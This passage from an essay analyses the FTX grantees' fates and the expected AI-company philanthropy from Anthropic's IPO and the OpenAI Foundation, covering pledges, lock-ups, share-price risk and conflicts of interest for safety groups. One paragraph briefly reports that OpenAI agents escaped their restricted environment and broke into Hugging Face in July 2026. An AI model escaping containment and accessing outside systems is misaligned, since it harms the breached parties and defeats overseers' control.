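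Reputation was the hardest asset to protect, because FTX's failure hurt even organisations that had managed their money well. Habryka thought the collapse had reduced activity at almost every organisation linked to effective altruism, but had affected LessWrong much less than 80,000 Hours or the EA Forum. Readers could keep using a website they found useful even if they no longer wanted to belong to a movement. Effective Ventures responded by checking donors more thoroughly and hiring more in-house legal staff. This was sensible, but it diverted money from projects to administration.

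### Why some grantees survived

Good work alone did not keep an organisation going. Open Philanthropy had asked people in its priority fields what had helped them start or do useful work. In a 2020 analysis of the answers, LessWrong cost $46 per weighted point of impact, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum. Lightcone later chose to publish these figures in a fundraising appeal, and they were only one of several things Open Philanthropy considered. But they suggest that Lightcone's near-closure had little to do with funders thinking its work was poor.

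What became of people and organisations seems to have depended mostly on whether they had another source of money. The Alignment Research Center had other supporters, Elicit found investors, and Lightcone had Tallinn and a large group of individual donors. Kettnaker found no other funder and had to leave. Quality still matters, because funders and investors prefer good projects, but a good project also needs someone who is free to support it. Lightcone had two large funders left after FTX failed, and one of them then withdrew for reasons unrelated to Lightcone's results.

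Low fixed costs mainly gave grantees more time to find new funding. The freelance researcher could stop work at once, with no staff to lay off or mortgage to pay. Lightcone survived despite a very large fixed cost because it had rental income, staff willing to take pay cuts and a lender willing to wait for the interest. If any of these had been missing, it might have closed before new donors arrived.

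These explanations rest on a few cases, and the same grantees often had several advantages. The Alignment Research Center had other funders, a strong reputation and most of its grant unspent, so its survival doesn't show which of these it needed. Lightcone and Kettnaker are more informative cases, because Lightcone had high fixed costs but survived when other people paid them, and Kettnaker could not continue even though he had only his own expenses to cover.

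### Whether the money was wasted

One view is that the episode wasted people's time and damaged trust. Kettnaker left his degree, at least for a time, another person moved countries for nothing, and Lightcone spent about $600,000 and much of its director's year on a legal dispute. People who saw this may be slower to leave a secure job for the next large donor. That caution would be reasonable, but it would make good projects harder to start even when the money is real.

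A more favourable view is that FTX paid for people to enter a field that later needed them, especially once AI safety grants grew in 2024 and 2025. Even someone who lost a grant might have gained enough experience to get a job at another organisation. One regrantor told the Future Fund that their first grant had led someone from the startup world to start a nonprofit. Elicit's growth also fits this view, since investors were willing to fund a project that philanthropists had helped build.

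It is hard to know how many people joined because of FTX, since interest in AI safety grew for several other reasons in 2022 and 2023. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher quoted in Lightcone's 2024 appeal, said he would not be surprised if most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one alarming essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. He based this impression on conversations with newcomers, so it is weak evidence too. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 also brought many new readers to LessWrong. Some FTX grantees would therefore probably have entered the field anyway, perhaps a year later and with a more reliable funder.

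The favourable view seems most convincing for small grants that paid for training and could end without much harm. It is weaker for people who gave up a permanent job or a place to live, because they would have needed to gain much more from the experience to make up for what they lost. FTX's money could still have helped the field overall, even if many grantees were worse off.

The available accounts are also a poor sample. An organisation that is still running has reasons to publish its history, especially if it wants donations, while the former staff of a closed project may have moved on. Suppose 35 of 70 organisations survived, and seven of the survivors but only one of the closed organisations published an account. Readers might conclude from these accounts that almost 90 percent had survived, when only half had.

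News reports can have the opposite bias, because a student who has lost a doctorate makes a better story than one who finishes a summer project and finds another job. The threat of clawbacks also kept people quiet. Habryka said he could not answer some questions without risking the confidentiality of his legal advice. A grantee with a small unspent award had little reason to attract the estate's attention before the deadline for lawsuits passed in 2024.

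A fairer test would follow everyone who applied to the fund's open call. The first reviewers judged that about 340 applications deserved fairly close consideration, and the fund supported about 60 of those, leaving roughly 280 serious proposals unfunded. If a larger share of the funded applicants than of the unfunded ones were working in AI safety or a related field a few years later, this would suggest that the grants had helped people enter or stay, though the fund may have picked people who were most likely to stay anyway. Researchers would need to include people who had left the field, since they are the most likely to have lost money or careers and the least likely to have written about it on a forum.

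## The AI wealth now expected: who has promised what, and when it can be spent

Four years after FTX failed, AI safety organisations are again expecting large donations from people who became rich quickly. Most of the money would come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the maker of ChatGPT. On paper, the sums are more than a thousand times what the Future Fund awarded. Charities have received very little of this money so far, and much of it may go to causes other than AI safety.

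| Source | Amount | Legal force | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70B | Fund already has the shares, but Anthropic owns the fund | No timetable |
| Anthropic employees' pledges | about $20B | Irrevocable once an employee gives the shares away | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching of those pledges | about $46B | Terms set out in company plan documents | Depends on employees' gifts |
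| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112B | Not binding | Part by mid-May 2027, the rest by mid-November 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | Foundation already owns the stake | At least $1B in the year from March 2026 |

The Anthropic amounts use the price at which it first sold shares to the public, $83.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its stock market listing, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Fortune's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion and the company's value at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic says roughly 20 percent of its shares will go towards the public good, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The holdings in the table come to about 18 percent, so the company's figure looks about right, but it combines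 shares Anthropic has already set aside with promises that individuals can withdraw.

Anthropic has set aside 846.8 million shares in its Public Benefit Fund, 5 percent of its shares as of 30 June. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, whereas an independent foundation would have its own board and a legal duty to spend its money on charitable purposes. Anthropic has promised to explain how it will govern the fund, but as of late November, when Canelakes wrote, the company had not announced a start date for giving.

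Anthropic has also said little about what the fund will support. According to the Associated Press, the company is considering large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and mentioned AI's effects on the labour market. An AI safety nonprofit could presumably qualify, though Anthropic did not give one as an example. The company ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political contributions (Sultan and Shah, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*).

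### Employees' pledges and the company's match

Anthropic employees can pledge some of their shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each one pledged by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who pledges 10,000 shares can therefore send 40,000 to charity.

About half the staff take part. Canelakes reports an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that they had pledged about $23 billion in shares, at roughly $95 each, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. If Anthropic matches every pledged share at one of the two rates, these figures imply that about $15 billion of the pledges qualify for the higher rate. Anthropic has around 5,300 employees, so the average participant would have pledged nearly $9 million, or somewhat less if former employees have pledged too.

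Employees' decisions are unusually important because the company's match would supply more than two thirds of the money in this programme. The match also gives employees a strong reason to follow through on their pledges. It is unclear whether an employee who has pledged shares but not yet transferred them can still withdraw the pledge.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. In its stock market filing, the company calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients, and no charity could sue if the money never came.

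In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same pledge at $37.8 billion. Anthropic was then valued at $380 billion, and the calculation used a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8 percent of the company. The pledge's value has roughly tripled in eight months, almost entirely because investors now think the company is worth more.

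David Callahan, editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer he expected the founders to keep their pledges eventually, but said very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and need time to choose where to give. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, pointed out that donors' values can change. Callahan's point is more worrying for an organisation with two years of funding left, because a founder could keep the pledge in full and still give most of the money in the 2040s.

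### How much depends on the share price

All of Anthropic's planned giving is in shares, so its value changes every trading day. The price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, less than a week after trading began, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. CNA put the shares at $122.18 on 3 December. They closed at $126 the next day, according to both *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on the German finance site Aktiencheck, and MarketBeat, a stock market data service.

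| | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $63B | $70B | $107B |
| Employees' pledges | $18B | $20B | $31B |
| Company matching | $41B | $46B | $70B |
| Founders' pledge | $100B | $112B | $170B |
| Total | $221B | $249B | $378B |

The figures for employees and matching assume that TechCrunch's estimate was right and that the number of pledged shares has not changed. The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

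The total rose by more than $150 billion in nine days, although nobody had promised any more shares. It could fall just as quickly. Analysts also disagree widely about the shares' value, with price targets listed by MarketBeat ranging from $90, set by the bank HSBC, to $181.90, set by the research firm Singular Research. At those prices the Public Benefit Fund would hold $76 billion or $154 billion.

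Charities could not sell all these shares at the current price. There are about 3 billion of them, three times as many as Anthropic and its shareholders sold in the listing. Selling them over several years would disturb the market less but leave the charities exposed to price changes for longer.

A high share price might also make the Public Benefit Fund larger. Each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 percent above a baseline, the board can choose to add another 2 percent of the company's shares to the fund. These additions are optional, though Anthropic's website describes a structure that "increases the stake as the company grows". TechCrunch reported that the baseline was the $83 listing price, which would put the first threshold at $124.50. The price on 4 December was just above this.

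Another 2 percent would be about 340 million shares, worth some $43 billion at $126. But Anthropic has not yet published the detailed rules, and one day's closing price may not be enough to pass the threshold. Even if the company passes it, the board can decide to add nothing.

### When the shares can be sold or given away

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and different shareholders have different dates. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* set out the schedule from the preliminary prospectus, and a second Aktiencheck article, also titled *Anthropic Aktie*, gave calendar dates and slightly revised amounts after the listing. The main stages are:

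- **19 November 2026:** employees and officers other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their shares, about 315 million in all.
- **15 December 2026:** up to 303 million more shares become available for sale.
- **5 January to 2 February 2027:** three more releases add up to about 1 billion shares.
- **After the results for 2026:** up to 1.7 billion shares become available two trading days later, followed by several smaller releases.
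- **By 17 May 2027:** up to 3 billion shares become available, possibly sooner if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results early enough.
- **By 18 November 2027:** the last restrictions on the founders end, or sooner after third-quarter results.

These are maximum amounts, and many shareholders may keep their shares. The release on 15 December would be worth about $38 billion at $126 a share. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that it is for investors who each own less than 0.5 percent of the company. The preliminary schedule grouped these investors with employees, but employees seem to have a separate timetable. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reported that employees can sell another 35 percent of their shares after the company's first results. The December release will therefore probably affect charities mainly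 through the share price, which could fall if many investors sell.

For later sales, most employees will have to use a trading plan, in which they fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many staff.

The Associated Press reported that many Anthropic employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some already have cash because Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026. Buyers reportedly struggled to find willing sellers because many employees expected the price to keep rising.

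From mid-May at the latest, the founders can transfer up to 29 percent of the shares covered by their lock-up. If 80 percent of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price, their full stake was worth $140 billion, so they could transfer up to about $41 billion. That would cover more than a third of their pledge, though they are not obliged to give any of it then. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sold about $280 million of shares in the listing.

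### Why money can wait in donor-advised funds

Many employees are likely to give their shares to donor-advised funds first. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy. The funds suit someone whose shares have suddenly become valuable, because the donor can claim the tax deduction before choosing any charities.

Suppose an employee puts 10,000 shares into such an account in May 2027 and Anthropic adds 30,000. At $83 a share, the account holds $3.3 million, and a newspaper might reasonably count all of it as given to charity. If the employee recommends grants of a tenth of the original amount each year, charities receive about $330,000 in the first year. If the employee is too busy to recommend any, charities receive nothing, and US law sets no deadline for grants. The account may also lose value in the meantime if it still holds Anthropic shares.

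Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, expected young AI workers to give faster than earlier generations because they could already see AI's effects. His company would benefit if employees believed this, but he may be right, since people who expect AI to change the world within a few years have little reason to save their donations for retirement. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also expected AI donors to feel more urgency, although he said few technology executives had managed to give away most of their fortunes. Neither had evidence yet about what Anthropic's employees will do once they can give freely.

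### The OpenAI Foundation

Unlike the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees, the OpenAI Foundation's wealth already belongs to a charity. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation kept control of the company and received about a 26 percent stake, which OpenAI then valued at $130 billion. By the end of the year, the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

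These figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The newspaper, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), said the value had almost certainly risen in 2026 as investors valued OpenAI more highly. But more recently, EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below internal projections.

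So far the foundation has given away very little compared with what it owns. It made about $7.6 million in grants in 2024 and $41 million in 2025. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI's risks, but gave no time frame. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That would be far more than it gave in 2025, but $1 billion is 0.6 percent of the foundation's holdings at the end of that year. At that rate the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend.

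The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so it is not bound by the rule that generally requires US private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion. The foundation may also need time to build a staff. In March it appointed Jacob Trefethen, a former managing director at Coefficient Giving, to lead its work on life sciences, and was still looking for an executive director, according to the Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

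### Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion a year

The best-known estimate of the combined giving comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. In her May 2026 post *The third wave of American philanthropy*, she calculated that AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year in "intended philanthropic spend". Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, so even the lower figure would increase giving by 6 percent.

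Ransohoff called the lower figure "napkin math". She valued OpenAI at $850 billion, which made the foundation's 26 percent stake worth about $220 billion. She estimated total charitable assets at about $370 billion, which leaves roughly $150 billion from Anthropic's founders and employees, based on a company value of $900 billion. Her estimate of $37 billion a year assumes these donors spend about 10 percent of these assets annually.

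*What should we do about all this AI money?*, a reply in Asterisk, a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, accepted that 10 percent was plausible for these donors. But it warned that both the assets and the speed of giving were very uncertain, because so much depended on the value of two volatile companies. A single figure of around $40 billion a year is therefore too precise.

The OpenAI Foundation's projected giving is the weakest part of Ransohoff's estimate. At 10 percent a year, the foundation would give $22 billion, nearly 60 percent of her total, but it has promised only $1 billion or more for its first year of large-scale grantmaking. If it gave $1 billion and everyone else gave what she assumed, the total would be $16 billion.

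Anthropic's part may be larger than Ransohoff expected. At $126 a share, the founders' and employees' pledges and the company's match are worth about $271 billion, compared with her $150 billion. She also wrote before Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund. Including the fund, 10 percent a year would be about $38 billion from Anthropic alone. But because of the lock-ups, donors could give only a small part of this before spring 2027. Her figure is therefore probably too high for the coming year, though it could be too low for 2028 or 2029 if the shares keep their value.

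### How much might reach AI safety

None of these totals shows how much AI safety organisations will get. Transformer, a news site about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, looked at where Anthropic employees' money might go but did not estimate a share for AI safety. Any percentage would be a guess without a survey of donors.

AI safety would get $160 million a year if it received 1 percent of $16 billion, and $3.7 billion if it received 10 percent of $37 billion. Even the smaller amount is more than Open Philanthropy was giving each year to all longtermist causes in early 2022. The larger could be far more than existing organisations know how to use. These percentages are illustrative, and the true share could lie outside them.

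The two companies' announcements so far suggest that their own giving will focus on causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. None of these programmes is mainly about preventing AI systems from escaping human control. Anthropic also gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending, not research funding.

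The company is also paying for some safety work through its business. It and Accenture, a consulting firm, expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation of advanced AI. The money could employ many people with the skills AI safety groups need, but it is not philanthropy, and small nonprofits cannot apply for it.

The OpenAI Foundation has made AI resilience one of its main areas of work and put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of it. His programme includes improving the safety of AI models, but also protecting young users and preparing for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. In 2024 the foundation gave $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling very capable AI systems. Together these were about a quarter of its grants that year, but the total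 was too small to show much about how it will divide billions.

Anthropic's employees seem more likely to support AI safety directly. Holden Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy's response to the FTX collapse and now works at Anthropic. He has written that many of his colleagues are "socially integrated into the AI safety community" and could become major donors to groups that review AI companies' safety claims. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice as many as from four other leading AI companies combined. But they are a small fraction of the staff, and effective altruists also care about other causes.

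Global health is the most obvious competitor for this money, because its charities can already use large sums. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving increased its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money for such work. The Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), a series of proposals for the new donors, covers vaccination and the health of mothers and newborn babies. Animal welfare groups expect donations too. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, told the Associated Press that he had contacted a couple of Anthropic employees but thought relationships with donors' advisers might matter more.

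Some donors who care about AI safety may fund politics rather than research. By March, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, at least two of them supporters of AI safety regulation. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000, more than his income for the year, mostly to candidates and other political work on AI safety. Such gifts could improve AI laws but would not pay the salaries of the people FTX once funded.

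Donors who want help choosing among AI safety projects can use advisers such as Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation. A few advisers could therefore influence a large part of the field's income. Critics also expect people whose wealth depends on an AI company to avoid groups that want to slow the industry down. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. She has accused Coefficient Giving of rejecting her organisation to serve Anthropic's interests. Her accusation does not establish why Coefficient Giving turned the group down, but the publication Transformer also said such groups were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic shares.

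Some of the best-known safety organisations will refuse part of the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, does not accept donations from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from AI companies' employees, so Anthropic staff who wanted to fund it would have to ask whether it would take their money.

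## How the 2022 failure could and could not recur

Fraud ended the Future Fund, and there is no public evidence of fraud at Anthropic. But FTX's donations could have disappeared without fraud. Todd had warned in 2021 that FTX could lose 80 percent of its value in a market crash, which would also have left the fund's grantees in trouble. Relying on a few people's shares in one young company created risks in 2022 beyond those from Bankman-Fried's dishonesty, and AI safety organisations could face those risks again.

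### FTX and Anthropic compared

| | FTX in 2022 | Anthropic in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wealth | Stakes in private companies that misused customers' deposits | Shares in a listed company with large sales |
| Donors | Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues | Seven founders, roughly 2,650 employees and the company |
| Legal force of promises | Agreements for particular grants, but none for renewals | Written terms for the company's match, but founders can withdraw |
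| Main asset | FTX and related holdings | Anthropic shares |
| Clawback | The estate collected from more than 50 nonprofits | Unlikely for employees' gifts of their own shares |

People who think the comparison is misleading usually point to the source of the wealth. The technology news site TNW's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) contrasted AI companies' real revenue with a cryptocurrency exchange that turned out to be insolvent. Anthropic's finances support this. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post on the company's stock market filing, put its revenue at $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and held $131 billion. Outsiders can also check these figures, as FTX's grantees never could, because a listed company has to publish its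 accounts.

A sound company's share price can still fall sharply. In the week of the listing, investors valued Anthropic at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). If investors paid 10 times the same sales instead, the shares would lose 75 percent of their value, even if Anthropic had lost no customers. Anthropic has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, by Zvi's count. That is six times the cash it held and nearly 12 years of sales at the third quarter's pace, so it will need much higher sales or more money from investors.

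The size of the fortunes provides some protection. If the shares fell 90 percent from their price on 4 December, rather than becoming worthless as FTX's did, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $17 billion. That is more than twice what Coefficient Giving has given away since it began. But if the founders gave away a tenth of that $17 billion each year and 1 percent of it went to AI safety, the field would get only $17 million a year.

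Grantees had a stronger legal position in 2022 in one respect, because a signed Future Fund agreement gave them a claim as creditors. No AI safety organisation has a similar claim on the Anthropic founders' pledges, since almost all of that money is anticipated and none of it is awarded.

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum post, predicts that an AI crash would be far larger than the FTX collapse but would not eliminate effective altruist funding. This may be right for charities whose donors made their money elsewhere, but it is less reassuring for a project that hires people because it expects donations from AI wealth.

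In a forum discussion in spring 2026, an Anthropic employee pointed out that the company was only preparing for a possible listing and that it would be a mistake to count on it. Another commenter accepted that Anthropic was not FTX, but still advised people to be very cautious about hard-to-reverse career decisions that depended on the listing.

The listing has now happened, which removes one of the doubts behind these warnings. But someone thinking of leaving a job needs to know whether a donor will pay their salary, and they cannot learn that from a successful listing. Sceptics of the FTX comparison are mostly right that the wealth is real, and the warnings did not depend on denying it.

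### What a clawback could still reach

Jeff Kaufman directs SecureBio Detection, part of a biosecurity group that the Future Fund had supported. He told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back donations that Anthropic employees had made from legitimately earned equity.

His argument seems right for most of these gifts. FTX's estate could demand money back because FTX companies had made the payments, but an Anthropic employee who donates shares is giving away their own property. If Anthropic went bankrupt a year later, its creditors would normally have no claim on that gift. A charity that had already sold the shares would keep the full sale price even if the shares later lost value.

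The argument is weaker for gifts from Anthropic itself, including the shares it adds to employees' donations. If the company went bankrupt within two years of a gift and had been insolvent when it gave it, the bankruptcy estate could try to recover the gift. This is unlikely for a company with so much cash, and giving away new shares costs creditors less than giving away money. An individual donor could also go bankrupt, perhaps after borrowing heavily against their shares, and US law protects individuals' charitable gifts only within limits.

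Kaufman's argument also covers only money that has already reached a charity. Even if FTX's estate had never asked for any money back, people like Kettnaker, the Cambridge student whose grant never arrived, would still have lost their funding.

### Lower prices and late payments

Anthropic's founders and employees have pledged shares rather than fixed sums, so the recipients bear the risk of a lower price. Suppose an employee promises 8,000 shares to a research group. Those shares would have been worth $590,000 at their lowest price, on 25 November, and about $1 million on 4 December. If the employee had promised $1 million instead, they would have had to sell more shares at the lower price to raise it. A charity can remove the risk by selling the shares as soon as it receives them, but it bears the risk until then.

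A late payment can close an organisation even if every donor keeps their promise. Suppose a group with nine months' runway hires staff in December 2026, expecting donations in the spring, when its donors can sell more of their employee shares. In May, a donor moves shares into a donor-advised fund and claims the tax deduction. The donor then takes six months to choose charities, and the grant arrives in November, two months after the group has run out of money.

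KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reported that some nonprofits were not counting on immediate donations. Kumar Garg, whose organisation Renaissance Philanthropy matches donors with scientific projects, said that putting philanthropic money to use was hard and "not an automatic step".

Even large advisers cannot predict how much they will receive. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation would be in future, because Anthropic's donors were individuals who would make their own decisions. A small AI safety group has even less information, and far less money to live on if it guesses wrong.

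### Donors who withdraw or choose other causes

If a longer-serving employee decided not to donate $1 million of shares, charities could lose as much as $4 million, because they would also lose the company's match. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The reserve makes the match more credible, but employees still have to donate their own shares first.

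Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and a severe critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that he trusted Anthropic's employees to mostly honour their pledges. His view is encouraging because he has no obvious reason to flatter them. Thousands of employees are also taking part, so a few who change their minds will make little difference, whereas Bankman-Fried could have cut off most of the Future Fund's money by changing his mind.

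Donors can also keep their promises and give nothing to AI safety. TechCrunch interviews summarised by UA.News suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and organisations associated with effective altruism. But Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities. An Anthropic employee who divided their donations the same way could give generously and still leave an AI safety group without enough money.

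It is hard to say how many Anthropic employees share the movement's outlook. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had pledged at least 10 percent of their income through Giving What We Can, according to the Swedish news site Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. That is equal to about 1 percent of Anthropic's current staff. More employees probably sympathise with the movement without having signed a pledge, but the figure is a reason not to treat the whole workforce as likely donors to AI safety.

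### Money that some organisations cannot accept

Some AI safety organisations would get no direct benefit even if Anthropic's employees wanted to support them. METR, for example, now says on its website that it cannot accept any donation "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier written that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. In March 2026, METR's rule against money from AI companies and their executives still seemed to allow gifts from ordinary employees.

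The AI boom may therefore make it harder for METR to fund itself. Barnes also wrote that fundraising limited METR's hiring because AI companies' pay was rising so quickly. METR has to compete with those salaries but cannot take donations from the companies' employees.

Other donors could help by moving their money to METR as Anthropic's employees start funding groups without such rules. Employees' money might also reach METR indirectly, since it lists pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy among its supporters. METR's published rule does not make clear whether it could accept a grant from a pooled fund that an Anthropic employee had contributed to without choosing the recipients.

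METR has a good reason to be strict, because an organisation that criticises Anthropic might lose donations from Anthropic's employees, even if none of them complains. Suppose a nonprofit gets a third of its income from them and finds a serious fault in one of the company's models. Its director might delay the report, soften its wording or choose a less awkward subject next time. A group that hopes for such donations could do the same. Wenar told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable always carries risks, and he doubted that companies could resist competitive pressure without industry-wide accountability.

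This worry is a prediction about incentives, and the critics have not documented a case in which employees' donations changed a safety group's findings. But accepting the donations can damage a group's credibility even if its findings stay the same. A forum commenter quoted by Transformer thought it would be easy to portray groups that took the money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders".

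The conflict could also concern Anthropic's competitors. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems, to investigate. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Redwood's money had come from Coefficient Giving. If Anthropic's employees become major donors to Coefficient Giving, people who own shares in OpenAI's main rival could help pay for an investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI could use this to cast doubt on the findings even if they were correct.

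Organisations differ in which financial ties to AI companies they accept. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Epoch AI has financial ties with AI companies including Google, and created a mathematics test for AI models with OpenAI, according to its *Support us* page. Epoch AI mainly studies trends, so financial ties probably damage its work less than they would damage METR's judgements about particular companies.

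Anthropic's safety policy recommends that AI companies have outside reviewers check their safety claims, and requires those reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A nonprofit holding donated Anthropic shares would have such an interest until it sold them. The Future Fund's grantees did not have this problem, because their job was not to assess FTX.

### Whether AI safety would need less money after a crash

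FTX's collapse cut funding for AI safety without making AI any safer. But if AI companies' shares collapsed because AI research had stalled, dangerous systems would probably arrive later, and the safety field could manage with less money for a while.

Suppose AI safety work needs $100 million a year, donors provide all of it, and a crash cuts their donations to $20 million. If AI progress slows enough to halve the need, donors can still pay for 40 percent of the necessary work. If the need stays the same, as it did after FTX failed, they can pay for only 20 percent. If AI becomes more dangerous and the need rises to $125 million, they can pay for 16 percent.

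How much the lower need makes up for the lost money therefore depends on why the shares fall. Leicht's *Bubble Politics* pointed out that AI investment only loosely follows AI progress. Investors can bet on AI's importance only indirectly, through assets such as chips, data centres and particular companies, any of which can lose value while AI continues to improve.

This happened in 2022, when shares in Meta and in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, each lost around 60 percent of their value. ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year and AI development sped up. Open Philanthropy was raising its funding bar at the time, partly because Meta's shares had fallen, so money for AI safety became scarcer just as the need for it was growing.

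Anthropic's first week on the stock market is a smaller example. Its shares fell 36 percent from their highest price on 19 November to their lowest on 25 November, then rose 65 percent to a new record by 3 December, based on prices from CNA. The Korea Times attributed the selling on 20 November to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off quickly enough, political obstacles to data centres and turmoil in Nvidia's leadership. It did not cite a stall in AI research, and one portfolio manager told the newspaper that investors did not think anything was inherently wrong with Anthropic.

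Competition could reduce AI wealth without any slowdown in AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* described growing pressure from cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If these models took Anthropic's customers, donors who hold its shares would become poorer while capable AI spread to more people. Safety researchers might then have more to do, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that thousands of people have already copied.

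Regulation is more likely to reduce both the money and the need for it. Mint's *Anthropic shares tumble 10% after blockbuster IPO, erase debut gains* reported that Democratic gains in the midterm elections could bring new rules for the industry and make data centres harder to approve. If new rules slowed the development of dangerous systems, some kinds of AI safety research would need less money. But governments would need people to write the rules and check that companies followed them. Berger told Smith that regulators could later hire experts whom philanthropists had trained, so some researchers who lost grants might find government jobs.

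Companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and higher interest rates make that borrowing more expensive. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the financial firm StoneX, told The Straits Times that fewer new data centres could slow Anthropic's development and reduce its future revenue. A debt crisis might therefore slow AI progress, but only after companies had used the computing power they already had, while donations could fall within weeks.

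A brief market panic would probably reduce the danger least. Anthropic could keep training new models with the cash it already held, while its employees waited for a higher price before donating their shares.

TNW warned that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems just when the need for checks grew. This seems right if competition causes the fall, but too pessimistic if AI research has stalled.

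A crash could also make some work more valuable. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that campaigners would have their best chance of restricting AI companies while the industry was weak. Groups that campaign for a halt to AI development probably depend less than other groups on donors from Anthropic, so they might lose less money.

Slower AI progress would help the field by giving everyone more time to make AI safe, but a researcher who had left a permanent job would still be out of work.

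### Why many donors can fail together

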